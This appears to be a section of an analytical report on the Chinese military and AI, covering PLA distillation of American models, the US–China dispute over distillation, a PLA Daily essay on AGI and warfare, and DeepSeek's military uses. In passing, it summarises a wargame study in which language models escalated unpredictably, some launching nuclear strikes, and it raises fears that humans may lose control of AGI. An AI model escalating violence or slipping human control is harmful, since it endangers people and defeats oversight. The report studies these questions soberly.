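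Researchers at PLA Unit 96941, a military intelligence and cyber-warfare unit in Beijing, gave the clearest explanation of their motive. They wrote in a 2025 paper that outside companies' models were unsuitable for classified information. They therefore had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 summarise software code, and trained a Chinese model on the summaries to run entirely inside military networks. Reuters describes the code as sensitive, but OpenAI runs GPT-3.5 on its own servers, so anything the researchers sent would have left China. That is hard to reconcile with their caution about classified information. Perhaps they used harmless code for training and kept the secret code for the finished model.

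Researchers at the North University of China, which has close links to the weapons industry, used Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku to write artificial examples. They then used the examples to train a program that sorts social media posts for monitoring and censorship. Anthropic told Reuters that it does not sell access to Claude in China, and that distilled models may lose the safeguards of the original.

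AsiaOne names no American teacher model in two other cases. Researchers at the National University of Defense Technology used distillation in 2024 to shrink an image-processing model until it could run on a drone, so the drone could keep analysing video after losing contact with its operators. Researchers at the AMS put a smaller target-recognition model on field hardware in a simulated naval operation. A laboratory can also distil its own model or another Chinese one, so the total of 80 papers is evidence that distillation is popular in Chinese defence research, but the number that drew on American models may be much lower.

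The researchers gave mostly practical reasons, saying they needed models that could handle secrets, fit on small computers and work without a connection. According to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese military used OpenAI, Anthropic AI outputs to train their defence systems* (2026), central and local governments also subsidise lighter models for drones and satellites, which gives researchers a financial reason to write about them.

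Based on the papers, Cheung told Reuters that military scientists were systematically capturing the reasoning steps of Western models, which is harder than copying answers, for use in surveillance, cyber warfare and tactical decisions. He has read far more of these papers than anyone else who has commented on them publicly. But his description does not fit the code summaries or the artificial posts well. GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku were cheap general models not known for their reasoning.

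Some Chinese military researchers worry that opponents could use distillation to copy China's own models. In January 2026 a team at the Army Engineering University examined "data-free distillation", which could let an opponent reconstruct what a model does without seeing its parameters. The team proposed ways to keep a model's public answers from revealing its logic.

### The quarrel between governments

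The American accusations concern commercial developers more than the army. Just Security traces them to 2024, when Microsoft's security researchers saw people with alleged links to DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's service. On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In April a White House memo, quoted at length by the trade body ASIS International, condemned such campaigns. In June Anthropic accused Alibaba of a larger operation, with 28.8 million exchanges in about six weeks. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reported that in July the administration accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's technology but defended open-weight models in general.

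In September, the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI followed with the most detailed official charge, in their joint advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They said that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies called distillation the "critical core" of how the six companies developed their models.

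Much of this is well supported. American companies can see the traffic on their own services, and Toner finds strong evidence that Chinese companies distil American models. The claim about the "core" is weaker, because the agencies infer it from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. The volume alone doesn't show how much the Chinese companies gained from distillation. A few billion tokens is small compared with the trillions used in a modern model's first round of training, but the teacher model's answers are usually used in later rounds, where a few thousand good examples can make a visible difference, as they did in Shanghai.

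The advisory's dates also seem inconsistent. NSA, CISA and FBI say DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models on material it took from a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025. That list includes GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September. Both came out after the period the agencies give, and too late to have helped train the original V3, released in December 2024, or R1, released the next month. The agencies may have meant later updates of V3 and R1, but they do not say so. The discrepancy weakens the list as evidence of how DeepSeek made the original models, which drew worldwide attention in early 2025, though it doesn't clear the company of distilling.

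Chinese responses have varied. At talks in Chengdu in July, officials defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, but made no firm commitment, according to an American official quoted in AsiaOne. On 27 July the commerce ministry took a harsher tone, calling the American charges baseless, a double standard and typical "AI hegemonism", and saying that many American companies distil Chinese models too, according to a summary by the Russian state agency Sputnik. Moonshot denied using distillation to build its Kimi K3 model.

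An American official familiar with the Chengdu talks told Reuters that Washington saw industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models had caught up as much as they had. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers disagreed, calling it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. If copying explains the progress, Washington has a stronger case for restrictions, and a memo from Fudan University in Shanghai points out that Anthropic used its February accusation to argue for export controls on chips. The developers also have a stake, since they want credit for their own work. Toner wants American companies to be better protected, but her view is closer to the developers'. She considers distillation unlikely to be the only or even the primary factor, and notes that it can speed up or replace some stages of training but can't be used to steal a whole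 model. Public evidence on how much distillation contributed remains poor, and hers is the safer estimate.

Beijing promotes distillation in China. In January 2026 eight government agencies included it in a plan to spread AI through manufacturing. Reuters found no document in which the government told companies to distil American models.

### What the borrowing says about the gap

Reuters concluded that Chinese defence institutions see leading American models as a source of insight and as "a way to close the gap". This is probably right for some researchers, since nobody trains a model on answers they think are worse than its own. But they are comparing the American model with the small model they can run. Every distillation involves such a difference, including Google's from Gemini to Gemini Flash, so it need not reflect any opinion about China and the United States.

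Price, familiarity and existing software explain the choice of GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku as teacher models better than admiration for the American frontier does. Researchers who wanted to copy the frontier would have picked something stronger. GPT-3.5 powered the first ChatGPT, and Claude 3 Haiku was the smallest and cheapest model in its family. Several Chinese models were better than GPT-3.5 when Unit 96941's paper appeared in 2025, though the researchers may have begun their work before that. The same reasons explain ChatBIT's use of Llama. In early 2024 Llama was the usual starting point for academics everywhere who wanted to adapt a model and had little money, and the Chinese team followed much the same method as the American students who made Vicuna.

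Alibaba may have had a more specific weakness in languages other than Chinese. In an April 2025 paper, its researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in those languages, which suggests that they thought OpenAI's models were better at them, or at least a quicker source of text. Shortage of compute is another motive, because a team with few chips saves a great deal of computing by starting from answers already produced on someone else's. This would be true even if the team thought its own methods were as good as the Americans'.

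Recorded Future judged in 2025 that Chinese defence researchers' intelligence tools very likely drew on models from Meta and OpenAI, and on Chinese models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and others. Taipei Times (2025) reported on tenders in which the PLA asked for DeepSeek. If the American agencies are right about how DeepSeek trains its models, an officer who buys one may still be relying indirectly on some American work, without having formed any view of it.

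A few direct statements provide better evidence of a perceived gap. DeepSeek wrote in its technical report on the V4 model that it was "approximately three to six months" behind the best models, as Lawfare notes. The Shanghai Jiao Tong researchers who had trained a model on o1's answers warned in the same paper that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for whoever was ahead to make breakthroughs.

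## An article on artificial general intelligence in the army newspaper

On 21 January 2025, PLA Daily gave a full page to *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, by Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng (2025) of the NDU's College of Joint Operations. They asked what would happen to war if AI became as intelligent as people. Their question was broader than those of the researchers who adapted Llama and trained on GPT-3.5's answers, who mostly wanted to get particular tasks done.

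Hu, a professor and engineer who held the rank of major general, is well known in the PLA. He was the chief designer of its first large-scale computer wargaming system, and Xi personally signed the order for one of his military awards. By 2020 his audio course on the science of war had been played more than 33 million times on the PLA's education platform. These details come from the article's English translator, who published the text on the forum LessWrong. Hu is presumably also the Hu Xiaofeng who wrote about ChatGPT in the same newspaper in March 2023. Officers would have reason to take an article by him seriously, although his reputation gives him no power over units or budgets.

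The article appeared in a long-running column on intelligentized warfare, and Xinhua republished it. The Center for China Analysis connected it with OpenAI's announcement of its o3 model a few weeks earlier, but Rong and Hu name no AI model or company and never mention the United States.

### More than an enabling technology

Rong and Hu begin with the view, which they attribute to "many" people, that large models are only an "enabling" technology. On this view, AI makes existing weapons smarter and more efficient but cannot bring about a military revolution. They compare it with cyberwarfare, which many countries once expected to transform war, an expectation that now looks somewhat exaggerated. The Chinese word for "enabling", *funeng*, is also a stock term in China's economic policy, so Rong and Hu were arguing against a familiar official way of talking about technology.

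They answer that AGI would be different because it would react faster and know more than any human, and above all because it would speed up science and technology in general. They say it would also make autonomous weapons so fast and numerous that attacking would become easy and defending hard. They add that AI's current military uses, from intelligence analysis to logistics, already go beyond "enabling".

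That last point is weak, because intelligence analysis and logistics are the kind of existing work that an enabling technology improves. The argument about science is better, since a machine that invents new weapons does more than improve old ones, but Rong and Hu give it one sentence and no example. They also use the term AGI loosely. The editor's note defines it as intelligence on a par with humans, yet Rong and Hu later call large language models "a representative form of AGI", and some of their evidence concerns deepfakes and drones that already exist.

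### First strikes and arms races

Rong and Hu consider whether AGI could end war, an idea they draw from the historian Geoffrey Blainey. By their summary, Blainey held that wars always result from mistaken estimates of strength or will, so both sides would have less reason to fight if AGI gave them better estimates. Rong and Hu accept that AGI would prevent many mistakes, but they object that some wars have other causes. They also argue that AGI is itself unpredictable and opaque, so it would add an "artificial intelligence fog", and that good predictions might make leaders overconfident and tempt them into desperate gambles.

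They then argue that if AGI favours the attacker, the best defence is to strike first. Suppose, for example, that a government expects to lose 100 if the enemy strikes first, 40 if it strikes first itself, and nothing if neither side attacks. If p is the probability that the enemy is about to attack, the expected loss from waiting is 100p, so striking first looks better once p exceeds 0.4. If AGI weapons reduce the loss from striking first to 10, the threshold falls to 0.1. The enemy can make the same calculation, and each side's fear of the other raises p. This is a security dilemma, in which steps that one side takes for its own safety make both less safe.

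The conclusion depends on the attacker losing only 10. Its losses stay that low only if the first strike destroys the enemy's ability to hit back. If the enemy still has nuclear missiles hidden on submarines, the attacker may lose 100 as well, and striking first gains it nothing, however likely an enemy attack seems. Rong and Hu base their argument on swarms of autonomous weapons, which matter most in conventional battles, and do not discuss whether nuclear forces would survive. An AI that could find submarines or disable command networks would make their fear much more reasonable, but they do not claim that AGI could do either.

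Civilian scholars in China disagree about whether AI threatens nuclear stability. Jia Zifang and Wang Dong (2020), in *人工智能技术对战争形态的影响及其战略意义*, concluded that AI strengthens the conventional deterrence of great powers and leaves nuclear stability intact. They wrote before ChatGPT and regarded AI as a tool that processes data by explicit rules, so their conclusion does not cover AGI. Ding Yi and Jiang Tianjiao (2025), in *美国军备人工智能化对中美战略稳定的冲击*, are closer to Rong and Hu. They warn of pre-emptive nuclear strikes and an arms race, but blame the United States for letting AI spread from conventional into nuclear arms. They want China to build its own intelligentized forces while promoting global rules and seeking common ground with Washington.

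Rong and Hu's own argument about arms races rests on how easily AGI would spread. They say that AGI has a lower threshold for use than nuclear, biological or chemical technology and fits easily into weapons, so countries that are behind may send immature AGI weapons into battle. Their evidence is that many small and medium-sized countries began buying drones in large quantities after recent wars. Drones are a fair comparison for the finished weapons, but a poor one for AGI itself if developing it takes computing power that few countries have. An open-weight AGI would spread much more easily, a possibility Rong and Hu do not mention.

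### The ultimate deterrent and the wargame

Rong and Hu use "ultimate deterrent" to mean a threat so powerful that nobody can use it, as with mutual nuclear destruction. They doubt that AGI could play this role. It acts fast and without empathy, which leaves little room for bargaining in a crisis, and because nobody has experience with it, each side may overestimate the other's capabilities. They also see a dilemma over who decides to fire. They think AGI deters much less if humans keep that authority, but giving it to machines makes human lives depend on something with no connection to them.

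The first half of the dilemma is doubtful and holds only where an attack would be over before anyone could respond, since nuclear weapons deter even though humans decide whether to launch them. The point about overestimating an enemy also doesn't fit well with Blainey, because a government that overestimates its enemy should be less willing to start a war, even if it buys more weapons.

The Center for China Analysis contrasts the article with work by other PLA-affiliated researchers, who expect AI to improve deterrence through better perception, clearer signals and faster decisions. They share some of Rong and Hu's worries, including that opaque systems make it hard to judge an opponent's real strength, and call for arms control. The center's analysts see an ongoing debate within the PLA.

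Rong and Hu's only experimental evidence is a wargame study "at Cornell University" in which large models "suddenly launched nuclear attacks", even when neutral. The study is *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), by Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues at Georgia Tech, Stanford and Northeastern University. Cornell only hosts the website where the paper first appeared. Press reports often mistakenly attributed the study to Cornell too, so Rong and Hu may have relied on them.

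Rivera and colleagues created eight imaginary countries and had a language model play all of them for 14 simulated days. Each day, every country could send messages and choose up to three of 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to nuclear attack. Another model then described the consequences. The researchers scored each action for severity, from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear use. They ran each of five models ten times in each of three scenarios.

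All five models escalated at first, sometimes in sudden jumps that the researchers could not predict. But in the neutral scenario, GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 made no nuclear strikes. For GPT-3.5 and Meta's Llama-2-Chat, nuclear strikes were about 0.2 per cent of all actions. The high figure, about 7 per cent, came from GPT-4-Base, whose stated reason for one nuclear attack was "We have it! Let's use it." This version of GPT-4 had not been trained to follow instructions and avoid harm.

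"Neutral" described a scenario in which no invasion or cyberattack had occurred before the game began, which also differs from what Rong and Hu suggest. The models were not told to act neutrally, and some of the countries had instructions to seek changes to the world order. The study, which Rivera and colleagues call a proof of concept, is decent evidence that language models can escalate unpredictably. It is weak evidence about AGI because it tested 2023 models, which differed widely. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 launched no nuclear attacks in any of the three scenarios. Newer tests include *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026). Hu had spent much of his career on computer wargames and was well qualified to raise these objections, but the article contains none of them.

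The authors rely on Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, when they discuss loss of control. Hinton said he had never seen a less intelligent thing control a more intelligent one. The authors ask whether humans could really control a powerful AGI and leave the question open.

### Human nature and military theory

Rong and Hu consider whether war would still be war if only machines fought. A simulation might even settle the outcome before anyone fired. They also borrow an argument from the historian Yuval Noah Harari that AI gains power over people through language. A machine that tells persuasive stories and fakes battlefield images could weaken an enemy's will to fight, or get humans to pull the trigger for it. They return here to cognitive warfare, which had preoccupied the military press in 2023.

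They answer that the form of war may change but its essence will not. War will still force an enemy to submit, and "human nature" will still be at its core. They say culture, history, behaviour and values determine human nature, and they think AI can hardly reproduce it, so AI must remain under human control and be "aligned" with human values. One reason they give for human control is that somebody might misuse AI in a moment of passion. The translator found this strange, because the people in control could be the ones who misuse it.

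The article discusses military theory most briefly. Scholars have fed classic works into language models and got some original ideas, so a model might help to reinterpret the theory of war. But Rong and Hu argue that war is also a practical science, and that AGI is "fundamentally incapable" of its practical side. This contradicts the article's own definition of AGI, because a machine as intelligent as a human should be able to learn from exercises and battle reports as a human does.

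In their conclusion, they nevertheless say that AGI will disrupt the concept of war far more than mechanization or informatization did. They advise readers to "boldly embrace" it but also to be cautious, and name two priorities for the coming period: learning to cooperate with AGI and guarding against an enemy's AGI "surprise strike". The Chinese word, *tuxi*, means a sudden military attack, so they mean something more violent than a rival announcing a better model, but they do not say what it would involve or who might carry it out.

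The danger of surprise depends largely on how long one country could have AGI to itself. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* presents a Western version of the fear, in which the first country to get AGI gains such an advantage that both sides rush to deploy unsafe systems. The Center for China Analysis' *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* argues that AI has no finish line and that competitors would copy AGI. It compares this to the American nuclear monopoly, which lasted only four years. A short lead could still matter in a war already under way, but if rivals follow within months and see each other's progress, a decisive surprise becomes much less likely. Rong and Hu do not say how long they expect a lead to last.

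### One Chinese term, two meanings

The Chinese term for AGI is *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能). *Tongyong* means "general" or "for general use", so the phrase can refer either to AI that matches humans or to AI that handles many kinds of task, such as ChatGPT.

Rong and Hu avoided the ambiguity. Their article uses the full Chinese term once, in the introduction that defines AGI as human-level, and the English letters "AGI" after that. In an afterword on the same page, the editor Ye Chaoyang used the Chinese term again when he described AI's progress from specialised to general and from weak to strong. He added that every time people think they have completed 90 per cent of the journey, they may have barely passed 10 per cent.

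The ambiguity matters more in official documents. In spring 2023 the Politburo called for the development of *tongyong* AI, the first time China's top leaders had used the term. A couple of months later, a People's Daily article explained the phrase. It contrasted general AI with specialised AI, which can do only one kind of task, and said that general AI was still at an early stage. The sceptic in *An anon asks the question*, ChinaTalk's imaginary debate between a believer and a sceptic, cites the article as evidence that the leaders meant general-purpose AI. Chan (2026) reads it the same way in *Does China care about AGI?*

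The passage Chan quotes is less clear. People's Daily also called general AI "strong AI", a common name for human-level AI, and said it could reason from one case to another as a human does. The contrast with specialised tools supports Chan's reading, while the comparison with humans supports reading it as human-level AI. The writer may not have distinguished between the two.

### Whether Beijing is seeking AGI

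Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, argued in a June 2025 paper, *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, that there was little evidence that China's leaders were directing an AGI effort. He thought the story of a race served Western companies. In September, he and Kristy Loke set out the case in *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* (The Wire China, 2025). They write that most of China's influential policy advisers see today's methods as a promising but probably inadequate step towards AGI. The leaders have not made AGI a national target. They want AI to help the economy move away from cheap exports, and there is no sign of a state project like the Manhattan Project.

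Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which draws on a forthcoming paper by Ó hÉigeartaigh and others, describes how American companies used the threat of China to seek military partnerships and lighter regulation. Those motives are a reason to check the companies' claims about China, but they don't show that the claims are false. Rong and Hu's translator says Ó hÉigeartaigh acknowledged in his June paper that he could not see into China's defence sector.

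Johnson (2025) argues the opposite in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*. He says foreigners are wrong to treat practical applications and AGI as alternatives, because spreading AI through the economy brings growth and legitimacy, which support the advanced research that could lead to AGI. This is reasonable, since a government could fund both, and a plan focused on factories and hospitals does not rule out a more ambitious goal. But few of the documents he cites clearly refer to human-level AI.

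| Johnson's evidence | Wording or content | Which meaning it supports |
|---|---|---|
| National AI plan, 2017 | One reference to "data-driven" *tongyong* AI models and theory | Either |
| Xi's speech on AI, 2018 | Calls for work in AI's "uncharted zones", without the term | Neither |
| Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, 2020 | Research on agents with core human cognitive abilities | Human-level |
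| Beijing city measures, 2023 | "New paths" to *tongyong* AI, plus computing, data and uses in medicine and finance | Mixed |
| Industry ministry meeting, June 2025 | *Tongyong* large models alongside industry-specific ones | General-purpose |
| AI Plus plan, August 2025 | Agents and adoption targets, with no direct reference to AGI | General-purpose |

The June 2025 meeting is the clearest example of the problem. Officials asked for the development of both general and industry-specific large models, a routine distinction between models with many uses and models built for one industry, such as steelmaking. Johnson concludes that AGI had been "written into the operating system of national industrial strategy". There is little more support for that conclusion in the AI Plus plan, which aims for 70 per cent adoption by 2027.

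His best evidence is the Beijing institute, which the city and two national ministries support. Its founder, Song-Chun Zhu, is a computer vision expert who returned from the University of California, Los Angeles. The institute's aim is close to AGI in the American sense. CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development* describes related projects in Wuhan, where the immediate aim was to bring AI into local industry and science. Public money in China clearly supports some research on human-level AI, but the amounts may be modest. ChinaTalk reports that in one funding round that included *tongyong* AI, the industry ministry wanted data centres with 1,024 AI chips each by 2025. American companies were building clusters of 100,000 at the time.

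Chan gives the fullest explanation of why Beijing might not be racing to build AGI. In his account, officials are unsure that present methods lead to AGI, expect to catch up even if America gets there first, and treat AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity or the internet. If Beijing were racing in secret, he would expect it to import as many advanced Nvidia chips as it could, take over data centres to concentrate their computing power, and stop companies from publishing their best models. In February 2026 he saw none of these signs. He also notes that the founders of several Chinese laboratories talk openly about AGI, which officials could have discouraged if they had wanted to hide an interest in it.

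These tests are useful because they depend on actions, not on how a phrase is translated, but they are better at detecting a sprint than a slower programme. A government that expected AGI in fifteen years might well limit chip imports now to help its own chipmakers. DeepSeek has since become partly state-owned, according to the Center for China Analysis' *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, and Chinese laboratories now generally define AGI as AI "smart enough to do human work". But DeepSeek still intends to publish its models, and a state shareholding can have many purposes.

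Johnson and Chan are partly answering different questions. The evidence supports Johnson's claim that Chinese governments fund work on human-level AI, and it supports Chan and Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim that there is no crash programme. Johnson's larger claim, that AGI is central to national strategy, depends mostly on taking the ambiguous term in its more ambitious sense. Chan testified to Congress in April 2026 that achieving AGI was not Chinese policymakers' goal. That goes somewhat further than his evidence, which is better at showing that they feel no urgency about AGI than that they are uninterested in it.

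### Chinese retellings of Western forecasts

American ideas about AGI reach Chinese readers quickly. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026) examined 61 mainland Chinese sources that discussed four Western essays, all of which predict superintelligent AI within a few years. Leopold Aschenbrenner called for a huge American government project in "Situational Awareness". "AI 2027", by Daniel Kokotajlo and others, describes a race between America and China. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote about the risks of powerful AI in "The Adolescence of Technology". "Superintelligence Strategy" proposes that states deter one another from building superintelligence.

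The coverage was serious and often sympathetic. About 85 per cent of the sources took no position on what they summarised. The AI 2027 and Amodei essays each probably reached more than a million readers, largely through technology and finance outlets and popular accounts on the messaging app WeChat. The only state-affiliated coverage came from one news outlet and one think tank.

Only 43 per cent of the sources mentioned competition between the United States and China, although it is a central theme of all four essays. The share was 60 per cent for AI 2027 and 18 per cent for Amodei's essay, which describes the Communist Party as a threat. Wall Street News, a Chinese financial outlet, translated almost all of Amodei's text but dropped the paragraph that singled out the party. A recruitment company changed "CCP" to "large state entities".

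AI Frontiers attributes the omissions mainly to self-censorship by editors and contributors, because the original essays are freely available in China and some outlets did discuss the rivalry. Readers may also have been more interested in the technology than in geopolitics. Whatever the cause, many Chinese readers have seen the forecast of rapid progress without the argument that America must beat China to it. A neutral summary doesn't show that the writer or the readers believed the forecast, and the study did not cover what officials or officers read.

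Rong and Hu also rely heavily on foreign ideas, taking much of their material from Blainey, Hinton, Harari and an American wargame. They too leave out the rivalry with the United States. Self-censorship is a less likely explanation in their case, since PLA Daily regularly writes about American military power. They may have found the general questions more interesting.

### What one article can establish

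The article shows that by January 2025 a prominent PLA expert on wargaming was considering AGI in the human-level sense, and that the newspaper's editors were willing to print his doubts about controlling it. This partly fills the gap that Ó hÉigeartaigh acknowledged in his evidence. The article does not show that the CMC shares these views or that the PLA has an AGI programme, and Rong and Hu mention no budget, organisation or date.

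Their insistence on human control was ordinary. Earlier that month, another PLA Daily article had said that commanders should plan and AI should carry out the plans under human oversight, according to Millennium Post's *AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield* (2025). Their suggestion that humans might be unable to keep control was unusual, though Chen and Xu had briefly raised a similar fear about ChatGPT in 2023.

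Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026), in *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed more than 100 journal articles and news items from January 2024 to July 2025, a period that includes Rong and Hu's article. They found little discussion of uncontrolled AI or the risk of escalation. Most of the research was about improving weapons and kill chains. They suggest that PLA researchers may not be interested in these dangers, may discuss them only in classified or internal journals, or may leave them to civilians. They had only abstracts or summaries for many journals, so they could have missed shorter discussions of risk.

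The translator found no follow-up to the article in later PLA writing, which turned to more practical subjects. Lim treats repetition as a sign of what the institution is committed to, and by that standard Rong and Hu's views on AGI remain those of two respected authors. A series of similar articles, or an AMS text that other departments had cleared, would be much better evidence of an official position. DeepSeek's release of its R1 model the day before the article appeared may also have drawn attention away from it, since military writers soon had a powerful Chinese model to discuss.

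## DeepSeek and the belief that the gap had closed

The Hangzhou company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model like OpenAI's o1, on 20 January 2025. R1 writes out its working before it answers. By 27 January DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT at the top of Apple's download chart, according to DW's *苹果应用商店下载量超越ChatGPT，DeepSeek究竟何方神圣？* (2025). Shares in Nvidia, the American company whose chips most AI developers use, fell 17 per cent in a day. Wang Hsiu-wen, at the Taiwanese defence institute, writes that the gap between Chinese and American AI then shrank quickly, especially in large models.

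The low reported cost caused much of the alarm. DeepSeek had built R1 on V3, a general model it published in December 2024. According to V3's technical report, the final training run took 2.788 million hours of chip time, or about $5.6 million at a rental price of $2 an hour. That figure leaves out earlier research and experiments, so the model cost much more in total.

V3 and R1 have 671 billion parameters but use only 37 billion of them for each word or word fragment. Each model consists of many specialised parts, and a small selector picks a few of them each time, which takes about an eighteenth of the calculation that using all the parameters would. The computer still has to hold all 671 billion parameters in memory, which takes a rack of AI chips. DeepSeek therefore published six distilled versions with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, which run on much smaller machines.

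Washington had banned exports of Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips to China in September 2022, so a model that needed less computing power was valuable to the PLA. Military users could also adapt R1's open weights, as the researchers who built ChatBIT had done with Meta's Llama. R1 was far stronger than Llama and came from a Chinese company.

### Technical success and "algorithmic sovereignty"

Chinese scientists quickly linked DeepSeek to chips. Wu Yanjun (2025), of the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Software, argued in *DeepSeek引发的AI创新和开源生态发展的思考* that cheap training and use had broken the blockade on high-end computing, and that open release let any industry run its own copy. One of his headings was "using software to make up for hardware". He also wrote that DeepSeek's models performed as well as OpenAI's.

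Within weeks, state media were linking DeepSeek's success to the army. In February Guangming Daily, a party newspaper for educated readers, wrote that DeepSeek was playing an "increasingly crucial role" in military intelligentization, as quoted in *China’s Military Reportedly Deploys DeepSeek AI for Non-Combat Duties* (2025) by FDD, a Washington research institute. Other state outlets said it could give commanders a better picture of a battle. FDD took this as a sign that senior commanders might be planning to direct operations with DeepSeek, but a general sentence in a civilian newspaper is poor evidence of their plans.

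Military researchers were more specific. In a Jamestown Foundation study, *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, Cheung and Lau (2025) found that PLA experts described DeepSeek as a base for other systems. They imagined a central reasoning model with added parts for particular military tasks, connected to systems ranging from reconnaissance and intelligence to communications and command. Two of the papers came from the 2025 China Command and Control Conference. A society chaired by an air force research unit runs the conference alongside an arms fair, where more than 500 private companies exhibited in May 2025, according to Wang Hsiu-wen. The event exists to bring the army and technology companies together, so enthusiasm there for a new Chinese product was to be expected.

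The political reading of DeepSeek is harder to establish. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, met Xi at a symposium in February 2025, and Cheung and Lau write that Chinese sources present the model as an achievement in "algorithmic sovereignty". Reuters' *DeepSeek Powers China's Military Drones, Robot Dogs* (2025) attributes the phrase to Beijing and explains it as less dependence on Western technology and more control over important digital systems. But the phrase may be the analysts' own label. Cheung and Lau give no Chinese original for it, though they do for many other terms, and they had shown Reuters their study before publication, so the two reports may have a single source for the phrase. The idea itself is certainly official, since "independent and controllable" technology has long been a goal of Chinese policy.

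Someone could believe that China could manage with its own models without believing that it had caught up. Two of the military papers that Cheung and Lau cite compare DeepSeek with GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023, so a favourable result showed only that China was level with a two-year-old American model.

Landship (兰德适普), a company that fits AI into military vehicles, went further in its white paper *DeepSeek 军用场景智能化应用白皮书* (2025), which was circulating by 11 February. It argued that using DeepSeek would show the world China's leading position in military technology and so deter opponents. Landship was advertising its services, and its account of the technology is unreliable. The white paper says DeepSeek updates its own parameters as the battlefield changes, but a published model stays the same until somebody retrains it. It also describes DeepSeek as combining text, images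 and speech, but R1 handles only text, and DeepSeek's image model, Janus-Pro, is a separate product.

### Supporters and sceptics

Cheung and Lau name two groups of supporters with influence in the defence world: the Chengdu Aircraft Design Research Institute, which is part of the state aircraft maker, and researchers connected with the National University of Defense Technology. Their main argument was that a model that needs less power and fewer chips can work on a drone, an uncrewed boat or a forward artillery post, and keep working when the enemy jams the link to headquarters. Specialists at the university's electronic warfare college also expected DeepSeek to combine reports from radars, satellites and drones, so that commanders could respond to enemy signals sooner.

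The numbers behind this case are weak. One paper from the university says DeepSeek's design uses about 40 per cent less energy in training than GPT-4-class systems. OpenAI has never published the energy it used to train GPT-4, so the comparison depends on an estimate. Energy saved in training also makes no difference to a drone, which only runs the finished model. Another paper says DeepSeek is about one-eighth the size of GPT-4 and can therefore fit on small platforms. GPT-4's size is secret too, and a model with 671 billion parameters does not fit on a drone, however large GPT-4 is. A small distilled version might fit, but it reasons less well.

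The clearest sceptics were at the PLA's Army Artillery and Air Defense Academy. They thought R1 was too big for small autonomous platforms and preferred the "more compact" V3, though it reasoned less deeply and sometimes gave dangerous tactical advice, such as assigning targets too aggressively. They were right to worry about size, but R1 and V3 have the same number of parameters, so V3 needs just as much memory, though it answers faster because it skips the long written reasoning. Perhaps they had a smaller version in mind.

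Defence institutes that tested the models found uneven response times and results that were hard to reproduce on a strained network, but they tested too few cases to support firm conclusions. Others feared that open release would help an enemy study or manipulate the model, or that secrets would leak. They also feared that nobody could explain or take responsibility for a lethal decision based on the model's reasoning. Supporters proposed checks across several sites, hidden marks to trace outputs, and stricter logins. These measures help against spying and tampering, though stricter logins would not prevent a model from recommending the wrong target.

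Cheung and Lau's footnotes suggest a less divided debate than their summary, which sets powerful institutions against sceptics. The paper with the 40 per cent figure is also their source for the security risks and proposed remedies, and the paper that praises DeepSeek's small size is one of two they cite for its technical faults. Much of the debate took place within individual articles, by writers who wanted the PLA to adopt DeepSeek and listed what it would have to fix first.

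Morris and Gao (2025) report in *PLA Watch #2* that the AMS's information centre tested eight large models on 1,557 questions about defence technology. The models did well on general knowledge of the field but showed a "significant gap" on current developments and on research into particular themes. The study appeared in February 2025, so the researchers had probably finished testing before R1 came out. R1's reasoning might have helped with the research questions, but it couldn't have made up for missing information about current developments.

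### From tenders to systems in use

Reports on DeepSeek in the PLA often mix up different kinds of evidence. Tenders show only demand, and patents show only designs. A prototype works at least well enough to be demonstrated, but soldiers use only fielded systems in their normal work.

| Use | Evidence | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment plans in PLA hospitals | Statement by the Central Theatre Command | Actual use, extent unknown |
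| Research at the Shenyang aircraft design institute | A senior designer's own account | Actual use by engineers |
| Norinco's P60 support vehicle | Public unveiling, February 2025 | A vehicle on show |
| Assessing 10,000 battle scenarios in 48 seconds | The developers' summary | A claim Reuters could not verify |
| Drone swarms that counter small aircraft | Beihang University patent filing | A design |
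| Various military tools | A dozen PLA tenders seen by Reuters | Demand |

The evidence is strongest for hospitals, although the 2025 accounts by FDD, Wang Hsiu-wen and Ali (2025), in *China’s PLA leverages DeepSeek AI for enhanced support operations*, all rely on the same South China Morning Post article of March 2025. That article also covered a manual from Nanjing's defence mobilisation office on using DeepSeek for evacuation planning, defence education and surveys of resources. By February 2026 FDD (2026) was calling DeepSeek an "integral part" of the PLA's work to streamline military healthcare. Hospitals are a natural place to start using DeepSeek because they produce a lot of paperwork and a doctor can check a draft before anyone acts on it.

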